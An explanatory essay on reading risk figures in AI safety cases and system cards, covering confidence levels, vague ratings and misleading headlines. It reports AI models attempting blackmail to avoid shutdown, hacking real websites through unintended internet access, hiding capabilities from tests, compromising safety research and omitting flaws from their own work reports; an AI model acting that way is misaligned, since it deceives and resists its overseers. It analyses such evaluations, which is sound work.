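A safety case might claim that a safeguard's failure rate is "below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence". The 1 in 10,000 is an upper limit on how often the safeguard fails, and the 95% describes the strength of the evidence for that limit. A reader who confuses the two might conclude that the safeguard works 95% of the time, or that it has a 5% chance of failing.

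A writer can state a lower failure rate from the same tests by accepting a lower confidence level, or a higher confidence level by accepting a higher failure rate. If a safeguard passes 30,000 independent tests without a failure, its developer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The developer could instead claim a rate below 1 in 6,500 with 99% confidence, or below 1 in 43,000 with 50% confidence, which sounds the safest but is the most likely to be wrong.

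What someone should expect on the next use depends on what happens if the claim is false. Peter Bishop and colleagues worked out the worst case in 2011. If an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is below y, the probability of failure on the next use is at most

x + y − xy

This limit allows for a system that always fails when the claim about it is wrong. For the safeguard, x is 0.05 and y is 0.0001, so the limit is about 5%, or 1 in 20. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

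The worst case is too pessimistic if the only doubt is about chance variation in the tests. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely, and then saw 30,000 passes, should put the probability of failure on the next use at about 1 in 30,000. The worst case matters more when the doubt is about whether the tests resemble real use, because if they don't, the 30,000 passes give little information about the failure rate in real use.

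Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 how little testing can establish about very rare failures. They discussed critical aircraft software, for which engineers had set targets as low as one failure in a billion hours. To support that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. They also pointed out that if people know little about a system except that it has run for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

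Their argument applies to AI models that have been on sale for a short time. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it found several supporting claims weak but still agreed with the overall rating, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Eight weeks without an incident, for example, would be good evidence against a rate of one every few days. But by the rule of three, they could not rule out an average of one every 2.7 weeks, and they would be almost no evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in fifty years. METR also had other evidence, including its own measurements of the model's capabilities.

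### When the argument itself could be wrong

A calculated risk is only as reliable as the reasoning behind the calculation. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in 2010 why this matters most when the stated risk is tiny. The total probability of harm has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The total risk is then about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the stated figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer lowered its figure to 1 in a billion with more calculations, the reader's total would fall only to about 1 in 100,000, so checking the argument for flaws would help much more.

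Flaws of this kind do happen. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add little to the explosion, but it added a lot, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted.

In safety engineering, a "defeater" is anything that would weaken or invalidate a safety claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence higher up, which would defeat a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind.

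One false claim can undermine many others. In Anthropic's August 2026 report, the first claim about misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's principles) is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to reason or act without leaving signs that monitors could detect. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence for this claim comes mostly from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize a test and hide them. A reader who treated Anthropic's claims as independent of one another would be too confident.

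### How AI safety cases handle confidence

The main claim of a safety case is usually a plain statement, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues asked how much confidence to attach to such a statement. They worked through an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks, and tried to assign probabilities to its lowest-level claims.

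They found this difficult, although the attempt helped improve the argument. One problem is how to combine the probabilities. Suppose the main claim needs ten smaller claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the reviewer should be only 60% sure that all ten are true. If they tend to be true or false together, the figure could be as high as 95%, and in the worst case it could be as low as 50%. To make the individual estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had language models act as an expert panel whose members give estimates, read each other's reasons and revise.

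Barrett later took part in an outside review of a real safety case from Google DeepMind. Six people put in about four months of work between them, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do this, and it would also need situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind concluded from its tests that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

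The reviewers found no analysis of how confident DeepMind needed to be in these claims, given what could happen if they were wrong. DeepMind listed some possible defeaters but did not quantify the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. It also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident.

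They also judged that the results gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" support to DeepMind's conclusion that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in real use. The situational awareness tests had the same gap between results and conclusion. A reader who saw only Gemini's poor scores could easily treat the stronger claim as established.

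The reviewers deliberately expressed these judgments in words rather than as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and many of the tests overlapped. A precise ratio would also have hidden the real dispute, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing.

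Some of the reviewers' strongest criticism was of the theory that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They gave two examples of ordinary mistakes that did enormous damage without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it is a weaker counterexample than they suggest. CrowdStrike is a better one, because they put the cost of the outage at $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

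The review has limits as a judgment on DeepMind. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on a release or published it as research, but they held the safety case to the standard for a release decision. They also praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and considered the gaps typical of the field.

### From "very low" to "low"

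Developers often summarize a long argument in a word or two. People may disagree widely about what such words mean, even when they chose them together. In 1951 Sherman Kent's office at the CIA called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people read climate scientists' probability words as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. If readers of safety cases do the same, they will think a "very unlikely" event is more likely than the developer meant.

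Anthropic's August 2026 report calls severe misalignment that is widespread but undetected "very unlikely", and harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these as 1% and 70%, which would imply a 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and its harm is not mitigated. Another might take them as 10% and 55%, which would imply a 4.5% chance, fifteen times as high. Mowshowitz doubts the second rating because a developer is unlikely to have mitigated a problem it hasn't detected.

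The overall ratings changed gradually. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed but called it "low". Anthropic used nearly the same wording for Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". In another assessment, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" but higher than before, so a reader who compared only the labels would have missed the increase.

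In August 2026, Anthropic changed its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, Anthropic believed that its claims, taken together, supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

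A single word therefore describes both the size of a risk and the strength of the evidence about it. A reader could take the new rating to mean that Anthropic had measured an increase in risk, or that it still thought the risk was very low but trusted its reasoning less. Lower confidence in an argument can justify a higher rating because, under Ord and colleagues' formula, the total risk rises when the argument is more likely to be flawed, even if the risk calculated within it stays the same.

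Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the new rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

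If the risk is rated low because safeguards work, it could stay low as models improve, but if it is rated low because models can't yet do much damage, it will probably rise with the next capable model. METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version. Mowshowitz gives a public reason for similar doubts. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three cases in which they hacked real websites, and Anthropic noticed only when it later reviewed its records.

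METR's review was "relatively lightweight", and METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change. These conditions are a reason not to treat METR's agreement as an independent measurement of the risk.

METR had made a similar distinction about an earlier rating, Anthropic's February 2026 description of the catastrophic risk from automated research as "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A conclusion can lack support and still be true, so this criticism alone gave readers no reason to think that the risk was high. But it meant that they could not treat "very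 low" as established.

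## What happens when others repeat the figures

Few people will read a 200-page system card, but many will see a figure from one in a news story, a wiki or a chatbot's summary. Writers who repeat a figure usually shorten the description of the test behind it, leaving out details readers would need to interpret the figure.

### An 80% "dishonesty rate" that measured honesty

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it made available only to selected partners. One test used questions about invented concepts, theories and research. Testers asked about each invention directly ("Does X exist?") and also with a question that assumed it existed ("How is X typically applied?"). Anthropic called a model dishonest if it said the invention did not exist when asked directly but answered the second question as if it did.

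Anthropic captioned the chart of results "Dishonesty rate", but the text below it makes sense only if the chart shows honesty rates. Mythos Preview had the highest score, 80.0%, and Anthropic described it in that text as the most consistent model and the most likely to push back on false premises. A reader who trusted the caption would conclude that Anthropic's newest model was its least honest.

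A chart two pages later had the same problem. It covered requests that a model could not fulfill because it lacked the necessary tool or the user had left something out, such as an attachment. Anthropic captioned the chart "Hallucination rate" and wrote that Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, although its numbers were the highest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card, lists the scores with the correct labels.

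| Test | Mythos Preview | Best score among the others listed | Anthropic's caption | What the number measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 80.0% | 76.0% (Opus 4.6) | Dishonesty rate | Honesty |
| Missing tools | 84.8% | 61.8% (Haiku 4.5) | Hallucination rate | Responses without a hallucination |
| Missing context | 93.8% | 80.8% (Sonnet 4.6) | Hallucination rate | Responses without a hallucination |

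A critic who noticed both charts suspected a labeling mistake. The critic worried mainly that other people, and future AI models trained on the card, would believe the captions, and that investors and safety researchers would act on them. Anthropic did not mention the labels in its first list of corrections on April 8, and it corrected the card again on April 14. Two days later it released Claude Opus 4.7, whose card included a chart of the "false premises honesty rate", with Mythos Preview at 80%.

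The figure is easy to misread even with the right label. The remaining 20% is not the share of ordinary answers in which Mythos Preview is dishonest. A model that believes in a fictional theory both times is consistent, so by Anthropic's definition it is mistaken rather than dishonest. Anthropic had also made the questions much harder because its models had scored too well on the previous version.

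*Honesty & Hallucinations* corrected the labels but left out Anthropic's warning about how the prompts were chosen. It describes the 84.8% for missing tools as "a dramatic improvement" over Opus 4.6, which scored 26.0%. Anthropic had filtered the prompts for cases where Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, so that model was bound to do badly. The gain was 59 points over Opus 4.6, but only 23 over Haiku 4.5. The Decoder's news article about the next model, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, explained in one sentence that the test cases were tailored to Opus 4.6's weaknesses.

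Another number from the same card changed meaning as people repeated it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests. The wiki entry *Claude Mythos Preview* quotes this in full, but under the label "Evaluation awareness ~29%", which could as easily describe the model's ordinary work. Anthropic withheld the model because it was so good at hacking, but at least one commentator later wrote that the 29% alone was enough to make Anthropic withhold it.

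### One test score in a headline

Mashable reported the Opus 4.7 card under the headline *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). The headline omits the name of the test, which matters more than the slight rounding up from 91.7%. The score came from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model will contradict its own stated belief when a user or a system prompt pushes it to. A reader who saw only the headline could reasonably think that 8% of Claude's answers are lies.

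The article explains the test and describes MASK as a representative example. But the card also included other measures of honesty and hallucination, and each would have produced a different headline.

| Test (higher is better) | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to its stated belief under pressure (MASK) | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| Rejecting false premises | 77.2% | 80% |
| Admitting that a tool is missing | 89.5% | 84.8% |
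| Admitting that context is missing | 91.8% | 93.8% |

A headline that said "77% honesty rate" would have been just as accurate and much less flattering. Mashable's headline also didn't mention that an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 95.4% on MASK, although the article did.

Further down, Mashable reversed two of the scores, as Anthropic had done in its Mythos Preview captions. It described 89.5% and 91.8% as "hallucination rates around 90 percent", when the actual rates were 10.5% and 8.2%. In the next sentence it called Anthropic's rates similar to OpenAI's, which ranged from 5.8% to 10.9%. That is true only of the correct rates, so the writer probably understood the results but worded them wrongly. Even with the correct rates, the comparison is flawed, because OpenAI's figures were for responses containing incorrect information, while Anthropic's were for requests that the model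 could not properly fulfill.

A headline can also widen a claim. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8, it said the model was around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without warning the user. Tom's Guide's *Claude Opus 4.8 just launched* reports this accurately, but its headline says the model is "far less likely to 'fake' answers". Someone who uses Claude for medical questions might find that reassuring, although the figure is about code.

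Developers make similar mistakes when they summarize their own results. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic describes a fall from 27.6% to 3.7% as "5-fold", although the first number is about seven and a half times the second. In June 2026 it corrected the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had rated alignment risk "low" although the body of the card rated it "very low". Both errors made Anthropic's models look worse than the results did, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than an attempt to promote them.

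### The 96% blackmail rate

Anthropic's most widely repeated safety figure may come from its June 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment". Researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers ran this scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

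The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and wrote that they had not seen this kind of behavior in real deployments. In a version that told Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test, the model attempted blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was a test.

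Fortune's headline reported an "up to 96% blackmail rate" when models' goals or existence are threatened. The headline is accurate, since 96% was the highest rate among 16 models, and it states the important condition that the models were threatened. But the window advertisement study found that many people treat an "up to" figure as typical. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted blackmail in only 1% of runs, in a version of the scenario adapted for it. The headline also omits that the company and its executive were fictional.

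TechCrunch left out the number and wrote, "Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail". The researchers had reported what models did in a scenario they designed, but "will resort" turns this into a prediction that isn't limited to that scenario. A month earlier, the BBC had covered a similar test from Opus 4's system card as "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Anthropic had designed that test so that the model could only blackmail an engineer or accept being replaced.

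TechCrunch's headline is more misleading than Fortune's, which could lead someone to overestimate how often models under threat attempt blackmail. A reader of TechCrunch's could come to expect blackmail from the chatbot on their phone, because the headline leaves out both the rate and the test conditions.

### Bad results under a reassuring summary

A figure can also lose its impact in the card itself, before anyone repeats it. In July 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published an analysis comparing Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed how well the companies reported their results, and did not test the models themselves.

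Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes the findings. The card disclosed three ways in which safety had got worse:

- The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.
- The model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection.
- The model had become worse at handling self-harm risks.

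Simula's researchers wrote that Anthropic reported these regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", which they considered the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and argued that the pattern extends across the leading developers. They also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

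Simula's own summary has one of the weaknesses it criticizes. It gives a ratio, "about seven times more likely," without a starting rate. It explains compromising safety research as actively working against attempts to test the model's own behavior, but doesn't describe the tasks. A journalist who repeated the sevenfold figure from this page couldn't judge how alarming it is.

In *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports*, Samadi (2026) argues that putting results in a table can make a safety claim look more settled than the tests justify. One of his examples is the scorecard for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated the model's persuasion risk "medium". In the tests behind that rating, text written by the model was no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. A reader who saw only "medium" could think that the model is usually more persuasive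 than people, or that it never is.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) wants readers to ask what the testers measured and what claims the measurement supports. She gives the example of a model that can spot errors that testers have added to published laboratory protocols. Spotting these errors is not direct evidence that the model could help someone work out why a real experiment failed. A headline writer who said the model can "fix lab experiments" would be claiming that second ability without direct evidence.

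Simula, Samadi and Batalis all reached their conclusions by reading documents closely. They identified what a reader could get wrong, but did not ask any readers what they had understood.

### Experiments on people who see accuracy figures

In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach tested how people respond when they are told how accurate an AI system is. Participants predicted the results of speed dates, saw a machine learning model's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy on earlier data and, in some experiments, how accurate it actually was during the task. They measured trust by how often people switched to the model's answer and by asking them directly.

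People trusted the model more when its stated accuracy was higher. Its accuracy during the task also affected their trust, and could change how much the stated figure mattered. This is fairly reassuring for ordinary uses of AI, where people can compare a published score with their own experience, but less so for safety figures. Most users will never see a model help with a weapon or attempt blackmail, so their experience won't correct a misleading number.

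Amy Rechkemmer and Yin extended this work in 2022 by also showing people the model's confidence score for each prediction. These scores affected how accurate people believed the model was. But the model's stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether people followed its predictions, especially once they had seen it perform.

Understanding a figure better doesn't necessarily help people act on it. In 2023 Gaole He, Stefan Buijsman and Ujwal Gadiraju gave 281 people a loan prediction task with advice from an AI system. Some saw the system's accuracy, and some also saw an analogy that explained it. The analogies did not help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. A second study with 248 people, using analogies from several subjects, had the same result. The researchers suspected that participants relied on the system too little because they overestimated their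 own ability.

Research on model cards themselves is more limited. In 2022 Anamaria Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people, who thought aloud as they used standard and interactive model cards. They spoke first to experts in machine learning and AI ethics, then to non-expert analysts who used such models at work. They concluded that the non-experts needed careful design and interactive features to orient them. The study can help designers lay out a card, but it did not measure whether people took a percentage as exact, rounded or guaranteed.

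No published experiment appears to have tested how readers interpret the percentages in a system card, so the linguistic findings about baseball hits, marbles and ticket sales apply to these documents only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because readers bring their usual understanding of phrases like "below 1%" to a safety report. It could still fail, since specialists may know enough about testing to avoid the usual inferences, and worried members of the public may distrust any figure from an AI company.

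### Language models as readers and summarizers

Many people now ask a chatbot to summarize long documents, so they may never read a whole system card themselves. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts, looking for conclusions that were broader than the originals. A summary might turn a result about the patients in a trial into a claim about patients in general, put a past result in the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

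Most of the models overgeneralized, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The equivalent change to a system card would turn "the model refused 99% of the test prompts" into "the model refuses harmful requests". Removing the number, the test and the past tense makes the result read like a promise.

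Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. They reported that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations, based on an odds ratio of 4.85. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a ratio of odds can differ from a ratio of probabilities. If people overgeneralized in 20% of their summaries, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, or a probability of 55%, which is 2.7 times as high as 20%. The models did much worse than people, but "nearly five times more likely" is roughly right only if people rarely overgeneralize.

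Language models' interpretations of numbers also differ markedly from people's, as Polina Tsvilodub and colleagues found in 2025 using the approach of Kao and colleagues' study of prices. The models knew what things usually cost but did not combine that knowledge with the speaker's words as people do. Their answers became more human-like when the researchers prompted them to reason through the steps of a rational speech act model. A chatbot that explains what a developer meant by "about 99%" may therefore reach a different conclusion than a person would.

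All of these models are now old. Anthropic's 2026 cards contain two tests that are relevant to summarizing, although neither used safety documents.

The test of missing context included prompts that mentioned a file the user had not attached. Mythos Preview scored 93.8%, which means that in 31 of 500 prompts it invented the missing material or otherwise failed to point out that it was missing. Someone who asks for a summary of a system card but forgets to attach it could get a plausible summary of a document the model has not seen.

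The second, from the Opus 4.8 card, is a better test of whether a model reports bad news. Testers gave each model a record of flawed coding work, presented as its own. The flaws included failed tests, missing features and unapproved design decisions. The testers then asked for a status report or a description of the changes, sometimes adding that the work looked great, but did not ask whether anything had gone wrong. Mythos Preview left out the important problems 27.6% of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so 3.7% of the time.

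Anthropic notes that the models had not produced the work in these records and that the records were shorter than many of the real ones in which the problem occurs, but it still considers the improvement genuine. The results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal to anyone who relies on a summary. They don't show how often Opus 4.8 would omit a margin of error or a warning about test conditions, which are easier to overlook than a failed test.

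Language models can also catch errors that people miss. The critic who questioned the "dishonesty rate" asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the charts in the Mythos Preview card had any problems. It flagged the false premises chart first, and also the one about hallucinations. One successful check doesn't show how reliable the method is, and a model asked to find problems may report some that don't exist. Still, Anthropic already had this older model, which could have caught the mistake before publication.

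## How to state a quantity so that it is read as meant

People who repeat a safety figure usually shorten it, so the developer has to decide which details the first sentence must include. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor" when the model scored better on tests that someone built. Readers will understand the phrase that way only if the developer tells them about the tests.

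### Building a full statement from "99% refusal rate"

In a hypothetical test, a developer sends a model 3,000 harmful prompts. The model refuses 2,850, answers 120 safely and gives harmful help on the remaining 30. The developer reports a "99% refusal rate".

"Refusal rate" is the wrong name for the 99% figure, which is the model's harmless response rate. The model refused only 95% of the prompts. Printing the counts also helps, because "2,970 of 3,000" can't be a rounded 98.6%. So does mentioning the 30 failures, because stating both outcomes made Mandel's participants more likely to read a number as exact.

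The developer also has to explain which prompts it used and how it ran them. Suppose its staff wrote the prompts in English and sent each one once through the API, with no system prompt or other safeguards. These details matter because, as OpenAI explains in its advice on outside evaluations, a model may finish a long task when the software around it saves progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler setup. For claims about what a system can do at its best, OpenAI wants evaluators to use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably have, and to report the tools, the budget and why they consider the setup credible. The test in this example supports a narrower claim about single messages.

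The next part is the grading rule. Batalis compares naming the capital of Laos from memory with picking it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. A right answer from memory is stronger evidence of knowledge. Similarly, a grader that fails any response containing a harmful detail will find more failures than one that fails only complete instructions.

Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of 98.6% to 99.3% for the harmless response rate when there are 30 failures in 3,000 responses. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends intervals for almost all results. It gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval of 74% to 89%. It describes this interval as the range of scores to expect from repeating the test with similar questions. That is a common mistake, because the second score would also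 vary by chance and would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six.

The interval doesn't account for grading errors, but the developer can estimate them by checking a sample. Suppose the grader was a language model, and staff reread all 30 failures and a random 300 of the 2,970 passes. They confirm 27 of the failures and find one harmful response among the 300 passes. At that rate, there would be about ten among all the passes, so the best estimate of the total is 37 harmful responses. But with a sample this small, the true rate among the passes could plausibly be as high as about 1.9%. That would bring the total to about 82 and the failure rate to 2.7%, almost twice the interval's upper limit of 1.4%.

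The last part is the conclusion, including what the figure does not support. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), a study of fault detection in a simulated system, has a table that lists a "forbidden inference" beside each kind of result. For example, an alarm from the detector must not be read as a diagnosis of a fault.

A refusal rate also needs a second figure for needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a research grant program, Anthropic asks researchers to measure both harmful help and needless refusals.

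| Part | What the developer prints (invented figures) | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Count and total | 2,970 of 3,000 responses were harmless (99.0%) and 30 gave harmful help | 99% is a rounded figure or a minimum |
| Reference class | English prompts that our staff wrote to ask for harmful help | 99% is a share of the public's requests |
| Setting | Single messages through the API, one attempt each, no system prompt or other safeguards | The rate applies to the finished product, or to people who keep trying |
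| Grading rule | Any harmful detail is a failure, and a safe answer is a pass | The model refused 99% of the prompts |
| Interval | 98.6% to 99.3%, with 95% confidence | The test measured the rate exactly |
| What the interval omits | Grading errors: staff agreed with 27 of 30 failures and 299 of 300 passes | The interval covers every source of error |
| Companion figure | The model refused 24 of 2,000 harmless requests (1.2%) | A higher refusal rate is always better |
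| Conclusion | The model seldom helps with single harmful messages like these. The test does not show how often users will get harmful help. | 99% is a promise or a forecast |

A one-sentence version has to leave some of this out, but it could read: "When we sent the model 3,000 harmful messages through the API, once each and without added safeguards, it responded harmlessly to 2,970 (99.0%; 95% interval 98.6% to 99.3%) and gave harmful help for the other 30; these figures are not a forecast for real use." If a journalist cuts everything after the counts, the reader still knows that the 99% describes a test.

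### Rewriting "below 1% uplift"

In an invented trial, 200 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model and the internet, and another 200 attempt it with only the internet. Fourteen people succeed in the first group (7.0%) and 13 in the second (6.5%). The developer prints "below 1% uplift", then revises it:

1. "Uplift was 0.5 percentage points." The relative increase is 7.7%, so "below 1%" was true only of the difference in points.
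2. "Uplift was 0.5 percentage points over people who had only the internet." The reader now knows the comparison.
3. "Fourteen of 200 people succeeded with the model and 13 of 200 with only the internet." The reader can now see that the difference is one person.
4. "The difference was 0.5 percentage points (95% interval: −4.6 to +5.6)." The trial is compatible with the model nearly doubling the success rate.
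5. "The trial was too small to show whether the model helps."

The fourth step shows that the original claim was unsupported. A developer who measured the same two rates would need about 13,600 people in each group to claim with 95% confidence that the true difference was below one percentage point. The 2026 laboratory trial with novices had 153 people in total.

The one-sentence version is "Fourteen of 200 novices completed the task with the model and 13 of 200 with only the internet, a difference of 0.5 percentage points (95% interval −4.6 to +5.6), so the trial was too small to show whether the model helps."

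| Item | Entry (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Succeeded with the model and the internet | 14 of 200 (7.0%) |
| Succeeded with only the internet | 13 of 200 (6.5%) |
| Difference | 0.5 percentage points (95% interval: −4.6 to +5.6) |
| Ratio | 1.08 (95% interval: 0.52 to 2.2) |
| Setting | Novices, one laboratory task, model safeguards off |
| What the intervals omit | Skilled users, other tasks, newer models |
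| Supported conclusion | The model probably did not raise success on this task by more than about 6 points |
| Unsupported conclusions | "No uplift" and "below 1% uplift" |

The comparison group and the state of the safeguards are easy to drop from such a table. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an article about AI safety reports, lists both, along with the threshold rule, among the things that must stay visible for the public to examine a claim. If one percentage point was the developer's limit for release, "below 1%" mixes the limit with the result. Two sentences would separate them: "Our limit is 1 point. The trial measured 0.5 points but can't rule out 5.6."

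### Rewriting "no successful attacks"

"No successful attacks" can sound like a record of what happened or a statement about what is possible. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a charity whose AI agent gets through 10,000 tests without leaking a donor's details. People could make four claims about it, each stronger than the last:

- The testers saw no leak in those tests.
- The agent passed the set of tests.
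- The agent will not leak details in use.
- The agent cannot leak details.

Testing can establish the first two directly. The third also depends on how closely the tests resemble the charity's work, and the fourth would need something like a permission system that keeps the agent away from the data.

In an invented example, 12 professional testers spend 25 hours each attacking a model's safeguards. They make 4,000 attempts at 40 harmful tasks and complete none of them, although three attempts obtain part of the information needed. The developer can revise its claim as follows:

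1. "Our testers did not succeed." This describes what happened, not what is possible.
2. "Twelve professional testers, working 25 hours each, completed none of 40 harmful tasks." The reader can now judge how hard they tried.
3. "Three of their 4,000 attempts obtained partial help." The reader can now see that "successful" meant finishing a whole task.
4. The developer adds an upper limit, which depends on what it counts.

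| Unit | Successes (invented) | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 0 of 4,000 | 0.075% |
| Tasks | 0 of 40 | 7.2% |
| Testers | 0 of 12 | 22% |

The first limit looks best but is the hardest to defend, because it assumes that 4,000 attempts by the same 12 people are independent. Zhu and Chang had a similar choice. Their method raised no false alarms in 20 separate components of the simulated system, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%, or in 54 combinations of component and demand level, which gives 5.4%. They based their safety decision on the 13.9% limit and reported the 5.4% limit only as a description.

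In the invented example, a customer might ask how likely another tester of this kind is to succeed in 25 hours, so the one-sentence version includes the limit for testers: "Twelve professional testers spent 25 hours each on 40 harmful tasks and completed none, although three attempts got partial help, and up to 22% of similar testers might succeed in the same time (95% upper limit)."

| Item | Entry (invented figures) |
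|---|---|
| Harmful tasks completed | 0 of 40 |
| Attempts that obtained partial help | 3 of 4,000 |
| Testers and time | 12 professionals, 25 hours each |
| Setting | API access, all safeguards on, no automated attacks |
| Definition of success | The tester finishes the whole task |
| Upper limit | 22% of similar testers, with 95% confidence |
| What the limit omits | More time, automated attacks, techniques found later |
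| Unsupported conclusion | Nobody can get past the safeguards |

### Formats that researchers have tested

Researchers have not tested these rewrites on readers, but they have tested similar formats in medicine, climate science and intelligence analysis.

Natural frequencies are counts that follow a whole group of cases through a test. In a standard problem about breast cancer screening, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive, or about 8%, have cancer. In the percentage version of the problem, 1% of women have cancer, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and 9.6% of women without it also test positive. Many people given this version answer that a woman who tests positive has a 70% or 80% chance of having cancer.

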